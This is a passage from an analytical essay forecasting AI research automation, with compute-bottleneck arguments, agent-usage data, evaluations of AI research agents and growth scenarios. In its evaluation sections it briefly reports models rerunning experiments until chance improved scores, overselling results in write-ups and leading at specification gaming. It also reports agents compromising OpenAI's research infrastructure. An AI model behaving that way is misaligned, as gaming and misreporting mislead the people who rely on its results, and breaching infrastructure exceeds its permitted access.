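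Nobody has a reliable value for ρ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to estimate how well labour replaces compute from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. That gives at most 44 yearly observations, and fewer in practice because Anthropic and DeepSeek didn't exist for much of that time. Whitfill and Wu also conclude that if ρ is negative, an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware would require past discoveries to make new ones so much easier that even a constant number of human researchers would eventually cause one. They find this fairly implausible.

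But that conclusion assumes that better software adds researchers without adding experiments. If software halves the compute an experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many. The number of experiments then grows along with the number of researchers, and the limit rises with them. This works well for ideas that researchers can test on small models. It helps much less with ideas they have to test on models as large as the newest ones, and Davidson's argument about scale suggests that many of the most valuable ideas are of this kind.

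Running AI researchers also takes chips that could be used for experiments. *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, by thezvi, quotes a mid-2026 statement from OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started out tiny, but if the trend continued, agents would soon take a noticeable part of the compute for experiments.

Large numbers of researchers also get in each other's way. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a July 2026 report in which Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers could make limited progress if nobody can divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Most models of an intelligence explosion leave out this problem.

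### Does AI already speed up AI research?

Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling about every month, which fits OpenAI's own figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher used about $600 of AI a day in mid-August 2026, at the prices outside customers pay. OpenAI's November update put the figure at $2,400 for October, up 62 per cent from September, which is a doubling about every six weeks. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noticed that spending had been flat from June into July. He guesses that the surge began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, much of the growth was a one-time jump, and it would be a mistake to extrapolate it as a trend.

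The agents also succeed more often. OpenAI estimates that between March and October, the share of tasks they completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for work that would take four to eight hours. The success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing the code that runs and serves models. Better serving code lets the same chips support more AI workers, so agents were weakest at one of the tasks that matter most for efficiency gains.

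OpenAI researchers' use of AI agents has grown much faster than the apparent benefit. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that agents' running time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. With ρ = −0.2, that would make software progress about 1.3 times as fast.

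Progress in OpenAI's models points to a similar or smaller effect. On OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is about 1.2 times as high, but the different periods and versions of the index could explain the gap, as could growth in OpenAI's compute. If software progress became 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast, a yearly efficiency gain of 3x would rise to between 3.7x and 4.2x (3^1.2 and 3^1.3). With compute growing 2.5x a year, the doubling time for AI labour would shorten from 4.1 months to about 3.6.

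People still supply most of the important ideas. According to the same iXBT article, OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers credited humans with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some pre-training researchers had developed solutions jointly with an agent. OpenAI had reported in September that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. Anthropic, by contrast, said in June that humans made only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions in its own research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Both accounts can be true if agents make thousands of small choices within projects that people chose.

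*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an independent test by Epoch AI in which two models had to invent a training technique without such guidance. Epoch compared their techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human method that teaches a model from its own mistakes and that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after allowing for its slower training. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

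Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups oversold the results. A person would therefore have to check everything they produced. Newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, did better but still fell short of it. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days each and $3,000 to spend on running the model. The agents did nearly all of the engineering themselves, including debugging rented chips and running hundreds of experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' results as conference reviewers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1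 out of 6.

The agents failed mostly because of poor judgement. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When automated reviewers criticised their research design, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their budget for running the model unspent, so more compute alone would not have helped. GPT-5.6 Sol, using different software, failed in much the same way on one of the questions.

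Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research. Much efficiency work has a clear target, such as the same score with less compute, and agents can test many changes against it. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test in which three models worked on a target that people had chosen, shortening the time it takes to train an image classifier to 94 per cent accuracy on one chip. It ranks Fable 5 first both at this task and at specification gaming, or exploiting loopholes in a task's rules.

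These tests used models from mid-2026 or earlier, so they could soon be out of date. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities needed for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Safety problems can slow research too. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in July 2026 after agents compromised its research infrastructure. In August, it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra again. The number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59 per cent within a week, but researchers used most of the freed chips for other work. Restrictions on a single model may therefore delay that model without slowing total research much.

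### Ten-year scenarios

MacAskill and Moorhouse use their views on limits and the feedback loop to estimate average growth rates for a decade. The first two scenarios in the table start from the present, and the other two start when AI does as much research as all human researchers. The last column is a new calculation that assumes running costs fall only with the square root of effective training compute.

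| Scenario | Training compute | Training efficiency | Inference compute | AI research effort | With the square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, no feedback loop | 2.5x | 2x | 2.5x | 12x | 5.6x |
| Rapid, with feedback loop | 2.5x | 8x | 2.5x | 50x | 11x |
| Conservative, after parity | no growth | 2.5x | 2x | 5x | 3.2x |
| Aggressive, after parity | 2x | 5x | 2.5x | 25x | 7.9x |

AI research effort doubles every 3.3 months without the loop, every 2.1 months with it and every 5.2 months in the conservative case. The paper's main text gives slightly lower growth rates for the first two scenarios, just over 10x and roughly 40x a year.

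The moderate scenario assumes a slowdown, yet its 12x is higher than the central estimate of 7.5x for today because MacAskill and Moorhouse count every gain in training as extra copies. Their 12x is better read as a guess at the combined value of more and better workers. The 5.6x in the last column is closer to a head count.

In three of the scenarios, inference compute also grows 2.5x a year for ten years, or nearly 10,000-fold in total. Companies could probably afford that only if AI had already sped up economic growth. The conservative case is less demanding, but AI research effort still grows ten-million-fold in a decade.

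### A five-year projection

A forecaster can include a slowdown in a projection by gradually lowering the growth rates of both inference compute and efficiency. Suppose the annual growth factor of inference compute falls from 2.5x in the first year to 1.5x in the fifth, while the annual efficiency gain falls from 3x to 2x. If each declines by a constant proportion, the compute growth factor is 88 per cent of the previous year's, and the efficiency gain is 90 per cent.

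| Year | Compute growth | Efficiency gain | Labour growth | Doubling time | Workforce, start = 1 | Workforce at constant rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5x | 3.0x | 7.5x | 4.1 months | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 2.2x | 2.7x | 6.0x | 4.7 months | 45 | 56 |
| 3 | 1.9x | 2.4x | 4.7x | 5.3 months | 212 | 422 |
| 4 | 1.7x | 2.2x | 3.8x | 6.3 months | 800 | 3,164 |
| 5 | 1.5x | 2.0x | 3.0x | 7.6 months | 2,400 | 24,000 |

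The workforce grows about 2,400-fold, compared with about 24,000-fold at constant rates. The doubling time rises only from 4.1 to 7.6 months, but the difference compounds. If growth then stayed at 3x a year, the workforce would reach 24,000 times its starting size about two years later than at constant rates.

Labour would grow about 6,600-fold if only compute growth slowed, and about 8,600-fold if only the efficiency gain slowed. Lowering both rates together is reasonable because slower hardware growth would probably reduce the supply of new efficiency ideas, and because the fixed capability level gets older every year.

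A working feedback loop would change the result far more than either decline. If the efficiency gain rose evenly from 3x to 8x (the rate in the rapid scenario) while compute growth still slowed to 1.5x, labour would grow about 77,000-fold in five years, and the doubling time would end at 3.3 months. This path needs AI systems that can do nearly all of AI research. In the 2026 tests, AI systems couldn't yet choose good directions or recognise when their own work had failed, so the slowing path is the better default for the next two or three years. Beyond that, the forecast depends mostly on r and ρ, which nobody has measured well.
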